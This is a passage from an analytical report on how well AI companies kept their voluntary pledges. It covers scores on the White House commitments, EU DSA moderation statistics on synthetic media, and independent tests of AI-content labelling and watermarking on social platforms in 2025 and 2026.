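Of the four pledges, only the child safety principles produced regular reports on individual companies. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports, but Portnoff explains in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that some companies would agree only to annual ones. The largest developers did not accept the quarterly schedule, but three small signatories did: Civitai, which hosts other people's AI models, and the image and video companies Invoke and Metaphysic.

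In unusually frank early reports, Civitai and Metaphysic both said in October 2024 that they had made no additional progress, according to Thorn (2025). Both cited other priorities, which for Metaphysic included raising money. By January 2025, Civitai said it had detected more than 252,000 prompts that broke its rules and removed 183 models optimised for making child abuse images. It still had no provenance signals for the models it ran in the cloud, a gap Thorn had first pointed out in July 2024. Metaphysic reported such signals in all its models, though only its own employees could use them.

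Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the first annual update, reports that companies had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and filtered several training datasets. But it found that adoption of provenance measures across open-source releases was "nearly zero", and warned that simple metadata was too easy to strip. Thorn did not verify any of the companies' data. It has since moved to annual reports for companies "who choose to participate", although every signatory had agreed to publish its progress. This change weakens the only reporting duty in these pledges that produced a company-by-company account of failings.

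### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues carried out the fullest assessment of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. They then searched the documents of all 16 signatories for evidence published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, which made 480 scores. They initially agreed on 75.6% of these and discussed the rest with their co-authors. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and doubts about how it applied to particular companies.

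Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published abstract and 53.3% in their detailed results. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Scores also differed greatly between commitments.

| Commitment | Average of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
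| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The abstract reports an average score of 17% for the security of model weights, with eleven companies scoring zero. The detailed scores differ, apparently because they give Palantir full marks on the grounds that it does not, as far as the authors know, develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero lowers the average to 17%.

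The same kind of default credit explains much of the high score for watermarking. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship models that generated audio or images, so they automatically received all four watermarking points. The other eight averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight belonged to the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials.

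To score 1 for visual content, one of the four indicators, a company had to have developed and implemented a provenance or watermarking system for images from its public models. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 0 because it intended to label AI images in their metadata but had given no evidence of doing so. Meta scored 1 for adding visible markers to photorealistic AI images, and Stability AI scored 1 for building Content Credentials into its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic also scored 1, because its models made no images.

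A company could therefore receive a point either for marking its images or for having none to mark. The point also did not measure how many images carried a mark. Stability AI also releases model weights openly, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy bypasses both the API and the credentials.

### Scoring disclosure

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Suppose one developer announces that it watermarks every image, but a fault leaves half of them unmarked. Another watermarks every image but never says so. The first would score 1 and the second 0. Only tests of the images, like those independent researchers ran in 2025 and 2026, could show how many each developer had marked.

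The researchers had good reasons for scoring disclosure anyway. They ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score, and they thought it fair to expect evidence for promises made with so much publicity. But only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A low score for the security of model weights is especially hard to interpret, since a careful company may keep its defences secret.

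High scores can mislead too, because they were based only on what companies disclosed about themselves. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, mainly on the basis of its safety report for the o1 model. A whistleblower had told *The Washington Post* that OpenAI rushed the testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week, and that "we basically failed at the process", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A similar account of o1's testing would not have affected the score. Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams, because its team reviewed AI products before launch. The layoffs that left YouTube with one global lead on misinformation policy could not lower Google's score.

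Two assessors could disagree about the same promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's programme of rewards for reporting bugs excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for that commitment, on the grounds that it had extended the programme to cover such problems. Stein-Perlman also thought the commitment was so vague that a programme with many exclusions arguably complied. Overall, he thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly.

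The scores also don't show that the pledges changed what companies did. Microsoft got part of its watermarking credit for co-founding C2PA, two years before it signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' business. If so, some of the high scores are due more to that existing fit than to signing.

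### The case for a first step

Supporters of the White House pledges mostly defended them as a beginning. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also presented the pledges as steps companies could take immediately while the administration worked on regulation. Several people told Transformer that pledges were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

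This argument is reasonable for watermarking. In mid-2023 it was unclear which signals would survive editing and copying, and a law written then might have required metadata that a screenshot removes. Some learning also took place between pledges. Wang and colleagues credit the 2024 pledges on sexual images with giving different companies different duties, rather than giving a chip designer and a social network the same ones. Thorn reports that it contributed to the EU's 2025 code of practice for AI developers, and that the principles were the basis of a draft technical standard.

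James Steyer, head of the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, was less hopeful in July 2023. SecurityWeek quotes his warning that "many tech companies do not actually walk the walk" after making voluntary pledges. Twitter had left the EU's disinformation code two months earlier, which gave his warning some support. The Brennan Center objects that companies got public goodwill when they signed and did not have to account for what they did next. A pledge can serve as a prototype for a law only if someone records how it worked, and the White House never set up a way to do that.

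### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI after taking office in January 2025. The voluntary commitments "were not undone", as Wang and colleagues put it. A president could do little to undo them because they were the companies' own promises, and no US regulation had yet replaced them. But the officials who had said they would enforce the commitments were gone, and the arrangement had provided for no other pressure on the companies.

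The scores don't measure whether companies did less after the inauguration, because the evidence behind them ends three weeks before it. Some developers have since done more watermarking. OpenAI, for example, added Google's SynthID to its images and audio in 2026. These developers may still be acting on what they promised the White House in 2023, but the EU's AI Act also contains marking duties, so a company that sells in Europe would have reason to watermark its output regardless of that promise.

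## What the companies' own enforcement figures show

Wang and colleagues could score AI developers only on what the developers chose to disclose. Outsiders have had more information about platforms since September 2023, when the EU began collecting a record of every decision by a large platform to remove or restrict a post. Some platforms also publish their own counts. This is a real improvement on the years before 2023, when there were hardly any figures on synthetic media. But the figures can't show whether a platform enforces its rule, because nobody knows how many posts broke it.

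### What a statement of reasons records

Platforms owe users an explanation when they remove or restrict a post, and the statements they file under the DSA are copies of those explanations without personal data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The statements cover posts that break the platform's own terms as well as illegal ones. The database does not hold the posts themselves, so a researcher can read that Facebook removed an image but can't see the image to judge whether Facebook was right.

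The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields of the form that a platform fills in. The platform has to give the restriction (such as removal, a label, or demotion, which means showing the post to fewer people), the grounds, a broad category of violation such as fraud, and the type of content. "Synthetic media" is one of eight content types, along with image, video and text, and a platform may choose several. The tag therefore describes the post, not the reason for acting on it. If a platform removes an AI-generated advertisement for a fake investment as fraud, it can tag the advertisement as synthetic media, even though it would have removed the same advertisement with real photographs.

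The form also has keywords for sexual deepfakes, but they are optional. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.58 billion statements that eight platforms filed between March and October 2024, and found that TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn had left every optional field empty.

One entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), shows how little a reader may learn. On 18 May 2026 TikTok removed a video posted ten days earlier, citing its misinformation rule and choosing the category for harm to civic discourse or elections. Its explanation describes the rule in general terms, as a ban on misleading AI-generated content, hoaxes and harmful conspiracy theories. TikTok gave the content type only as "Video". The video may have been a deepfake or a person making false claims on camera, but either way it is missing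 from any count of synthetic media.

### 153 million statements

Sekwenz filtered the database for the synthetic-media tag and found 153,138,573 statements filed between 25 September 2023 and 28 April 2026. Facebook filed about 118.3 million of them, Instagram 31.4 million, X 2.7 million and Threads 0.7 million, so Meta's three services accounted for 98%.

| Restriction | Statements (millions) | Share of all tagged statements |
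|---|---|---|
| Removal | 129.79 | 84.8% |
| Demotion | 19.08 | 12.5% |
| Label | 1.42 | 0.9% |
| Other limits on visibility | 1.16 | 0.8% |

The platforms reported acting on their own initiative in 98% of cases, without a formal notice from a user or an official flagger. This figure does not measure how many other posts they overlooked.

Most AI labels evidently never enter the database under this tag, so the table does not show that platforms label only about one in a hundred pieces of synthetic media. TikTok alone reported AI labels on 22.5 million videos in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) in the second half of 2025, more than fifteen times the number of labels in Sekwenz's snapshot, which covers all platforms over two and a half years. When a creator adds a label, the platform has made no moderation decision, and a platform could reasonably argue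 that a neutral notice such as "AI info" does not restrict access to anything. The tagged statements are therefore mostly about posts that broke some rule, and one would expect platforms to remove such posts often.

Platforms also use the tag differently. Of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied, Instagram and X seem to use it, while TikTok and YouTube do not. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's statements carried the tag, and in 99.97% of those cases Instagram had removed or demoted the content. Almost none of these entries record a label, although Instagram was labelling AI posts throughout the period. Facebook's large total is just as hard to interpret, because Facebook may have more AI content than other platforms, moderate it more strictly, or apply the tag more readily.

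### The missing denominator

Harbour, the invented video platform from the earlier examples, requires users to label realistic AI video of real people and removes videos that lack the label. Suppose it accurately reports 10,000 removals in six months. Readers can't tell from that figure how well the rule is working unless they also know how many unlabelled videos users uploaded in that time. If users uploaded 12,500, Harbour caught 80% of them and the rule is working well. If they uploaded 200,000, it caught 5%, and anyone who ignores the rule will probably get away with it.

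A second report would not help much. If removals fall to 5,000, Harbour may have dismissed its reviewers, or users may have learned to label their videos. If removals rise to 20,000, detection may have improved, or there may be far more fakes.

Harbour could estimate the missing number by drawing a random sample of its videos and having people check each one for AI. Platforms do publish some figures with a denominator. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) states that fewer than 1 in 10,000 views in the EEA in the first half of 2025 were of videos that the company removed as harmful misinformation. But the figure counts only views of videos that TikTok found, so a platform that never looked for misinformation would report a rate of zero.

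Sampling would also be harder for AI video than for most other content, because reviewers would miss some convincing fakes. The estimate would probably be too low, but outsiders would still learn more from it than from a count of removals.

### TikTok's two half-years

TikTok reports on labels and removals every six months under the EU's disinformation code. Its two reports on 2025 are a real example of the problem with Harbour's figures. *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) summarises the first half of the year, and the March 2026 report covers the second.

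| TikTok in the EEA | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with an AI label | About 8.7 million labelled by creators and 5.5 million automatically | 22.5 million |
| Videos removed under the rule on edited and AI-generated media | Fewer than 25,000 | 172,621 |

In the first half of 2025, TikTok's removals fell by 53% while both kinds of label increased. Greer, a TikTok policy director, reported this under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns", which makes the fall sound like progress. It may have been, if more creators were labelling videos that TikTok would otherwise have removed. But in the second half, removals rose about sevenfold, while the number of labelled videos rose by more than half. TikTok could present that rise as progress too, by attributing it to better detection, but the counts also fit a surge in misleading AI videos.

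The removals don't directly measure whether TikTok enforces its labelling rule, either. They include AI content that TikTok bans even with a label, such as a fake endorsement by a public figure, as well as media edited without AI, so an outsider can't tell how many creators lost a video because they failed to disclose AI.

TikTok publishes one figure that suggests how much harm the removed videos could have done. Users in the EEA had viewed videos removed under this rule 516 million times, compared with 462 million views for videos removed as misinformation. Evidently some misleading AI videos reached large audiences before TikTok acted. Dividing the views by the removals would not give a valid average, because TikTok counts removals by where the video was posted and views by where the viewer was.

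The worldwide figures are larger but have the same gap. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches*. TikTok attributed 1.8% of the removals, or roughly 3.2 million videos, to edited media and AI content. By early 2026 it had labelled more than 3 billion videos in all, IT-Online reports. TikTok knows how many videos users upload, but that total doesn't show how many needed an AI label.

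Even one company's totals are not always comparable from one report to the next. TikTok reported removing about 112 million items in its separate DSA report for the second half of 2025. Global Dating Insights notes that this total included comments for the first time. Comparing companies is harder still because their reports differ in structure, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out. The paper also warns that companies can meet the DSA's formal requirements with minimal or vague information.

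### Meta, YouTube and X

Meta reported how many items with AI labels people saw in October 2024, but not how much AI content had no label. For 2025 and 2026, the database adds tagged removals and demotions on Facebook and Instagram. YouTube's action against AI content is harder to find there because YouTube files such cases without the tag. Rijsbosch and colleagues say that platforms disclose limited information about AI labelling and its results.

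X's entries are the strangest. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed the 353 million statements that eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. X had tagged 99.8% of its 466,400 statements as synthetic media, most of them as pornography or sexualised content. Taken literally, this means that X acted on almost no other kind of content. It also reported acting on every item on the day it appeared, without any automation.

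X's own transparency report, which covered a partly overlapping period, was very different. Violent speech and abuse made up 69% of its actions against content, and X used automation for 36.5% of these. Shahi and colleagues checked again a year later and found no significant change in X's entries. They considered the pattern implausible because deepfakes are hard to find manually at scale.

A fault in how X's software fills in the form would explain the tags better than a focus on deepfakes would. YouTube had a milder version of this problem. About 83% of its early statements had only the keyword "other", and it explained that it had not finished matching its own categories to the database's. Whatever the cause, X's 2.7 million tagged statements are poor evidence that it enforced its synthetic-media rule.

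Researchers could detect the problem because EU law required X to publish two sets of figures, which contradicted each other. Trujillo and colleagues found a similar conflict at TikTok, which reported automatic removal for 45% of content in its transparency report and 95% in the database, though the two figures covered different periods. Such comparisons can reveal bad reporting but not how many fakes a platform missed.

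The database can be more useful when platforms fill in the form precisely. Shahi and colleagues looked for changes in moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and found almost none. They could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or had filed statements too vague to show a change. The exception was LinkedIn, where a spike in removals that September clearly involved election misinformation because the platform had chosen the specific category for elections. The dates it gave also showed that users had posted the comments in mid-July. Part of the problem is therefore how platforms complete the form, which the Commission could improve by making more fields compulsory, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend.

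### Less access for outsiders

Outsiders who wanted to estimate the missing denominator would need to collect large numbers of posts, which has become harder. Twitter once gave researchers free bulk access to posts through its API. In early 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company, it began charging for access, even for research. Trujillo and colleagues report that this and similar restrictions at Reddit stopped many social media projects. They attribute the restrictions to changes in management and partly to AI developers' unauthorised use of posts as training data.

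In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved applicants. Meta had started labelling AI content three months earlier, so outsiders lost CrowdTangle when they had a new promise to check.

The DSA gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues cite independent investigations that found widespread obstacles. The Commission's investigation of TikTok over researchers' access was still open in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The platforms' research interfaces also omit AI labels, so approval alone would not give researchers that data. Rijsbosch and colleagues scraped posts, but on X and YouTube they could not reliably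 tell whether the creator or the platform had added a label.

Older statements of reasons also become harder to obtain. Under the European Commission's retention policy, users can search for individual statements for six months and download the daily files for 18 months. The Commission then moves the files to internal storage and keeps only summary statistics on the public dashboard, for five years. On that schedule, the files in which Trujillo and colleagues found X's odd entries should have left the download page by the end of June 2025. Anyone repeating the analysis after that would need a saved copy.

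## Independent tests of AI labels, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can test a platform's labeling by uploading a known number of AI files and counting how many get a label, though they cannot count all the AI posts on the platform. Journalists and academics ran such tests at least four times between October 2025 and September 2026. Researchers also searched for existing posts, judged which were AI-made and checked those for labels.

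The two methods measure different things. Someone who uploads a file straight from an AI tool knows that AI made it, and any signal the tool added is still in place, so the platform only has to read it. With posts in circulation, researchers usually have to judge by eye what is AI-made, and another platform or a person may have removed a file's signals. Samples of these posts are closer to what users see, but they make it harder to tell who is to blame for a missing label.

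### Uploads with the signals intact

In October 2025 Indicator reported on 516 posts with AI images and videos that it had published over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest was the most effective at labelling images, with a success rate of 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse on technical grounds because each company controls what its generator writes into a file.

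For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post generated one video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube showed any disclosure. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and was visible only to users who opened the description. All eight platforms stripped the credentials from the file.

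The test used only one clip, so it cannot establish a failure rate, and not all the platforms had promised to label such a video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no ties to the standard. Twitter had belonged to the coalition behind it until Musk bought the company. TikTok and LinkedIn therefore failed to do what they had announced, while the other platforms that showed no notice had promised less.

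Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that whether content was labelled depended on the AI tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

IPTC, which maintains one of the metadata formats involved, traced many of the misses to incompatible formats. OpenAI and Google's Gemini put their AI notice in a C2PA record but use different versions of the standard. Meta AI puts the notice in ordinary photo metadata, in IPTC's format. LinkedIn apparently read C2PA but not IPTC's format, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and missed Meta's output. Pinterest read both formats but could not handle Google's more complex records. Each platform therefore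 missed one of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%.

Instagram seemed to read only IPTC's format, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Pinterest could not read the Google records, and its classifiers evidently did not make up for this. They should have helped, because Pinterest's help pages, as Gao and colleagues recorded in 2025, describe them as detecting AI content "even if the content doesn't have obvious markers".

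### Ten tools and four platforms

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested a wider range of AI tools on 21 September 2026. They asked each of ten tools for a photorealistic image and a video of a person walking down a street. Three tools offered only one of the two, so the researchers had 17 files. They used empty accounts to post all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube as well. After 24 hours, they checked for automatic labels. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

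| AI tool | Machine-readable signal in the files | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA and SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | C2PA | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 5 of 7 |
| Adobe | C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | C2PA; SynthID in the image only | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA and SynthID | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Other metadata | 1 of 7 |

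According to the abstract, the uploads carried standard provenance signals, but Luma's two files had only a visible watermark. Without Luma's seven uploads, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, or 65%. They labelled files with a C2PA record more often (28 of 38) than files with only other metadata (6 of 14). The test used at most one image and one video per tool, so one unusual file can change a tool's score considerably. All the uploads also came from a single account in a short time.

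Some of the missed labels were the AI developer's fault. Luma gave the platforms no signal to read, and Meta AI still attached no C2PA record, as Indicator had complained in March. But the platforms also failed to label ten uploads with intact C2PA records, which they could have read.

TikTok's misses are the clearest case of a company not doing what it had announced. It started reading Content Credentials in May 2024, and in the September test it labelled C2PA files from Grok and Gemini. But it missed both of OpenAI's files, as it had missed *The Washington Post*'s Sora clip eleven months earlier. YouTube, which also names C2PA metadata among its detection methods, missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok. In March it had labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC. It is impossible to tell from a single upload whether YouTube got worse or the OpenAI file was unusual.

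X had promised the least and labelled the fewest files, 7 of 17. Although it names no detection method, it labelled files from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway as well as from its own Grok. It missed both files from Adobe, one of the companies that created Content Credentials.

YouTube and Instagram each labelled one Luma file that had no machine-readable signal. YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May, and Instagram sometimes adds the words "Likely made with AI" to a post's description. Unless they read the visible watermark, both platforms can therefore recognise at least some AI content without the developer's help.

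Of the 36 labels, six of the 14 on Instagram and one of the five on YouTube seem to have appeared only in the post's description, since Rijsbosch and colleagues mark these results differently and only those two platforms place labels in descriptions. If so, 29 of the 59 uploads, or about half, had a label that users could see without clicking.

### Signals lost in the upload

The researchers also downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, to see which of the original signals remained. Most were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still find, which fits the design of hidden watermarks. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, where another platform or a careful viewer could find it. YouTube did so in some files.

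Someone who downloads a labelled video from Instagram and posts it elsewhere will therefore often post a file with no readable metadata, without having tried to hide anything. The second platform can fairly say it had no metadata to read, but the first platform removed it, and both may belong to the coalition that promotes its use.

A hidden watermark solves part of this problem. In November 2025, Indicator gave Gemini lightly edited screenshots of ten Gemini images from its first audit, and Gemini identified all ten as Google's. But Gemini no longer identified another image correctly after a student cropped it heavily and added random distortions to its pixels. A watermark also helps only people who have a tool to read it, and OpenAI had not released its detector for Sora's hidden markers when *The Washington Post* tested the app.

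By August 2026, some developers had opened their detectors to the public, but many had not. Indicator and WITNESS looked for a public detector at each of 13 large providers of AI tools, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney, and seven appeared to have none. Only one company's detector recognised every test image from that company's own generator. When a platform shows no label, a viewer who suspects that a picture is AI-generated therefore often can't check with the company whose tool may have made it.

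### AI posts in circulation in 2025

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) at the research group AI Forensics studied what people find when they search for ordinary subjects. In June 2025 they searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump and their translations, using accounts set up for Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged each of the top 30 results without seeing labels or captions, so that a label could not influence their judgement.

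About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and over 80% of that imagery was photorealistic. On 16 June, 58% of the AI content on TikTok had no label and no disclosure in its caption. Ten days later the figure was 41%. The two rounds used the same design, except that one hashtag was missing for Spain in the second, so the 17-point difference suggests that any single percentage of this kind is not very reliable. Instagram's results contained far less AI content, and three of the 13 AI posts carried a label.

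Creators had added nearly all of the labels on TikTok, and the researchers found only one video that TikTok itself had labelled. Labels appeared on 17% of videos that mixed AI imagery with real footage, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI. Yet a fake scene between two real ones is probably more likely to deceive viewers than a video made entirely with AI.

A label can also disappear when someone reposts a clip. Stanusch and colleagues traced a TikTok video of a huge explosion, which a user presented as real footage from Iran, to a YouTube channel that specialises in AI explosions. The channel had disclosed the use of AI in its description and YouTube showed a label, but the TikTok copy had neither a disclosure nor a label.

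From 13 August to 13 September 2025, the same group's *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI content. Among about 25,000 of the nearly 44,000 posts collected, 55% had no label or disclosure. Creators had applied TikTok's label to 30% and mentioned AI in the caption of another 12%. TikTok had added its own label to 1.38%. Only one creator in ten labelled consistently, and three in ten never labelled their posts.

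The 55% figure applies only to mass producers of AI videos on TikTok. The researchers found the accounts through a personalised feed that they had trained to show such content, and they counted everything from an AI-only account as AI-made instead of checking each post. Some of the unlabelled posts may have been cartoons, which TikTok does not require users to label.

TikTok reported that it had applied almost two in five of the AI labels in the European Economic Area itself in the first half of 2025, which suggests far more automatic labelling than among the 354 accounts, where it applied about one official label in 23. Both figures can be true if TikTok was mostly labelling the output of its own AI effects, as Indicator's first audit suggests, while the mass producers used other companies' video generators. In that case, TikTok's total would be a poor guide to how it treated the accounts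 that posted the most AI content.

### Fourteen of 43 deepfakes

Rijsbosch and colleagues also ran the largest of these studies of circulating posts to cover several platforms. At the end of August 2026, they opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and collected what the platforms showed them for 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords concerned subjects where a fake could do public harm, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". On Instagram and YouTube, they collected only short videos. After removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several pictures or videos, they had 10,722 left.

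In the searches on risky subjects, 19% of posts on Instagram carried an AI label, compared with 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. Nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts in this set were AI-made, so X may label very little of its AI content, or its results may have contained less of it.

To find out which posts should have had a label, three authors examined a random sample of 500, with 125 from each platform. All three judged the first 50, and two of them judged each of the rest. They called a post AI-made only if they could point to clear visual signs, such as impossible shadows or garbled lettering. They then judged whether someone with little digital experience, watching once at normal speed, could take it for real. Two coders agreed on this second judgement in about 84% of cases before discussing their differences.

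The researchers found 75 deepfakes, 32 of them among the 100 posts from the AI keywords. The other 43 came from the 400 posts on risky subjects and included invented war footage and AI scenes hidden inside longer compilations. Of these 43, 14 (33%) carried an AI label. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

If the 43 cases were a random sample of such deepfakes, the 95% confidence interval for the labelling rate would run from roughly 20% to 48%, so it is unlikely that the platforms labelled most deepfakes of this kind. Each platform had only about eleven cases on average, too few to rank the four companies.

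The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for deepfakes that the coders failed to recognise. They did miss some, since five posts they had classed as unclear or as showing no sign of AI carried an AI label. Missed deepfakes make the platform look worse than it is if it labelled them, and better if it didn't.

It is also unclear who added the 14 labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues call them "platform-applied" in the abstract, which suggests that the platforms detected the deepfakes themselves, but "platform-based" in the detailed results. The second term is more accurate, because they counted any label in the platform's standard format, whoever had added it. On X and YouTube, they could not reliably tell creators' labels from the platform's own. In the full dataset, creators had added 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok. If creators also added about 40% of the 14 labels,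 the platforms found only eight or nine of the 43 deepfakes (about a fifth) on their own.

X does not require users to label AI content, so an unlabelled deepfake does not always break a platform's rule. Instagram's rule did not yet cover images, but the researchers collected only video there, so the exclusion of images cannot explain the missing labels on Instagram. They also counted realistic fakes made without AI, though at least 72 of the 75 deepfakes were probably made with generative AI.

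The sample leaves out anything the platforms had already removed, so a platform that deletes its most dangerous deepfakes within hours and leaves harmless ones unlabelled would do badly in this test. But later removal did little to make up for missing labels. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked again two to four weeks later, only four of the deepfakes were gone, three from TikTok and one from Instagram, and two of those had been labelled. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms or the users had deleted the four.

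Labels were much more common on AI content that the researchers had found through the AI keywords. People who write "madewithai" under a video have little reason to hide its origin or remove the signals that reveal it, and many probably use the platform's label as well. Viewers needed labels least on this content because the keywords already disclosed that it was made with AI.

### What improved, and what the rounds can't show

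Indicator's second audit found progress since the first on every platform except Instagram, and Google was attaching C2PA metadata to its output more consistently. Results from the September 2026 uploads look better still for the three platforms that both groups tested.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
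| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The percentages in the two columns are not strictly comparable. Indicator used many files from three companies' tools, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used one or two files from each of ten. A platform that detects Google's signals but not Meta's will score higher in a test with more Google files, even if it has changed nothing. The tests also differed in their mix of images and videos and in the number of accounts and devices. YouTube's apparent rise from about half to 63% is based on eight videos and could easily be due to chance.

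Instagram's rise is too large to dismiss that way. In March it apparently ignored C2PA records, and in September it labelled files from all six tools that attached them. That strongly suggests Instagram had started to read C2PA or had found another way to recognise these files. The labelling of output from the companies' own AI tools also changed. In October 2025 Google and Meta regularly missed output from their own generators. In September 2026 Instagram labelled the image from Meta AI, YouTube labelled the video from Gemini, TikTok labelled both files from CapCut, and X labelled both files from Grok.

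For posts in circulation, the best sign of progress is the share of labels added by platforms rather than creators. In 2025 AI Forensics found that TikTok had added almost none of the labels on its posts. In the 2026 dataset, creators added 37% of TikTok's labels and TikTok added the rest. The two samples differ in their keywords and kinds of account, but the gap is wide. Labels became much more frequent on YouTube videos uploaded after June 2026, shortly after YouTube introduced its detection system, though a surge in AI videos would have had a similar effect.

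David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator in March that the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". This is too sweeping for the companies that later improved, but their improvement doesn't refute it. New legal duties on AI content took effect in the EU and California in August 2026, between the March and September tests, and companies had long known they were coming. No test can determine how much of what the companies did was to keep a promise and how much was to prepare for a law.

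Meta changed its rules on 2 December 2026, after the last of these tests. It announced that users must label realistic AI images as well as video and audio, and said it would limit the reach of unlabelled posts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). None of the tests measures how well Meta enforces the new rules.

### What the companies replied

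The companies said little in public about the 2025 results. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave Indicator information on background, did not dispute its findings and described labelling as work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond to Indicator. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon told *The Washington Post* that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy and that "adoption will take time". LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record to the *Post*, and Meta, OpenAI, Snapchat, TikTok and X did not respond to it.

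Nobody named a particular technical obstacle on the record. Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI, whose members include several of these companies, asked the companies to name any such obstacle so that others could help solve it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and has been a driving force behind C2PA, instead told Indicator that many platforms read the C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. If so, in some cases where labels were missing, the platform had detected that a post was AI-made but did not tell its users.

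### When there is no signal to read

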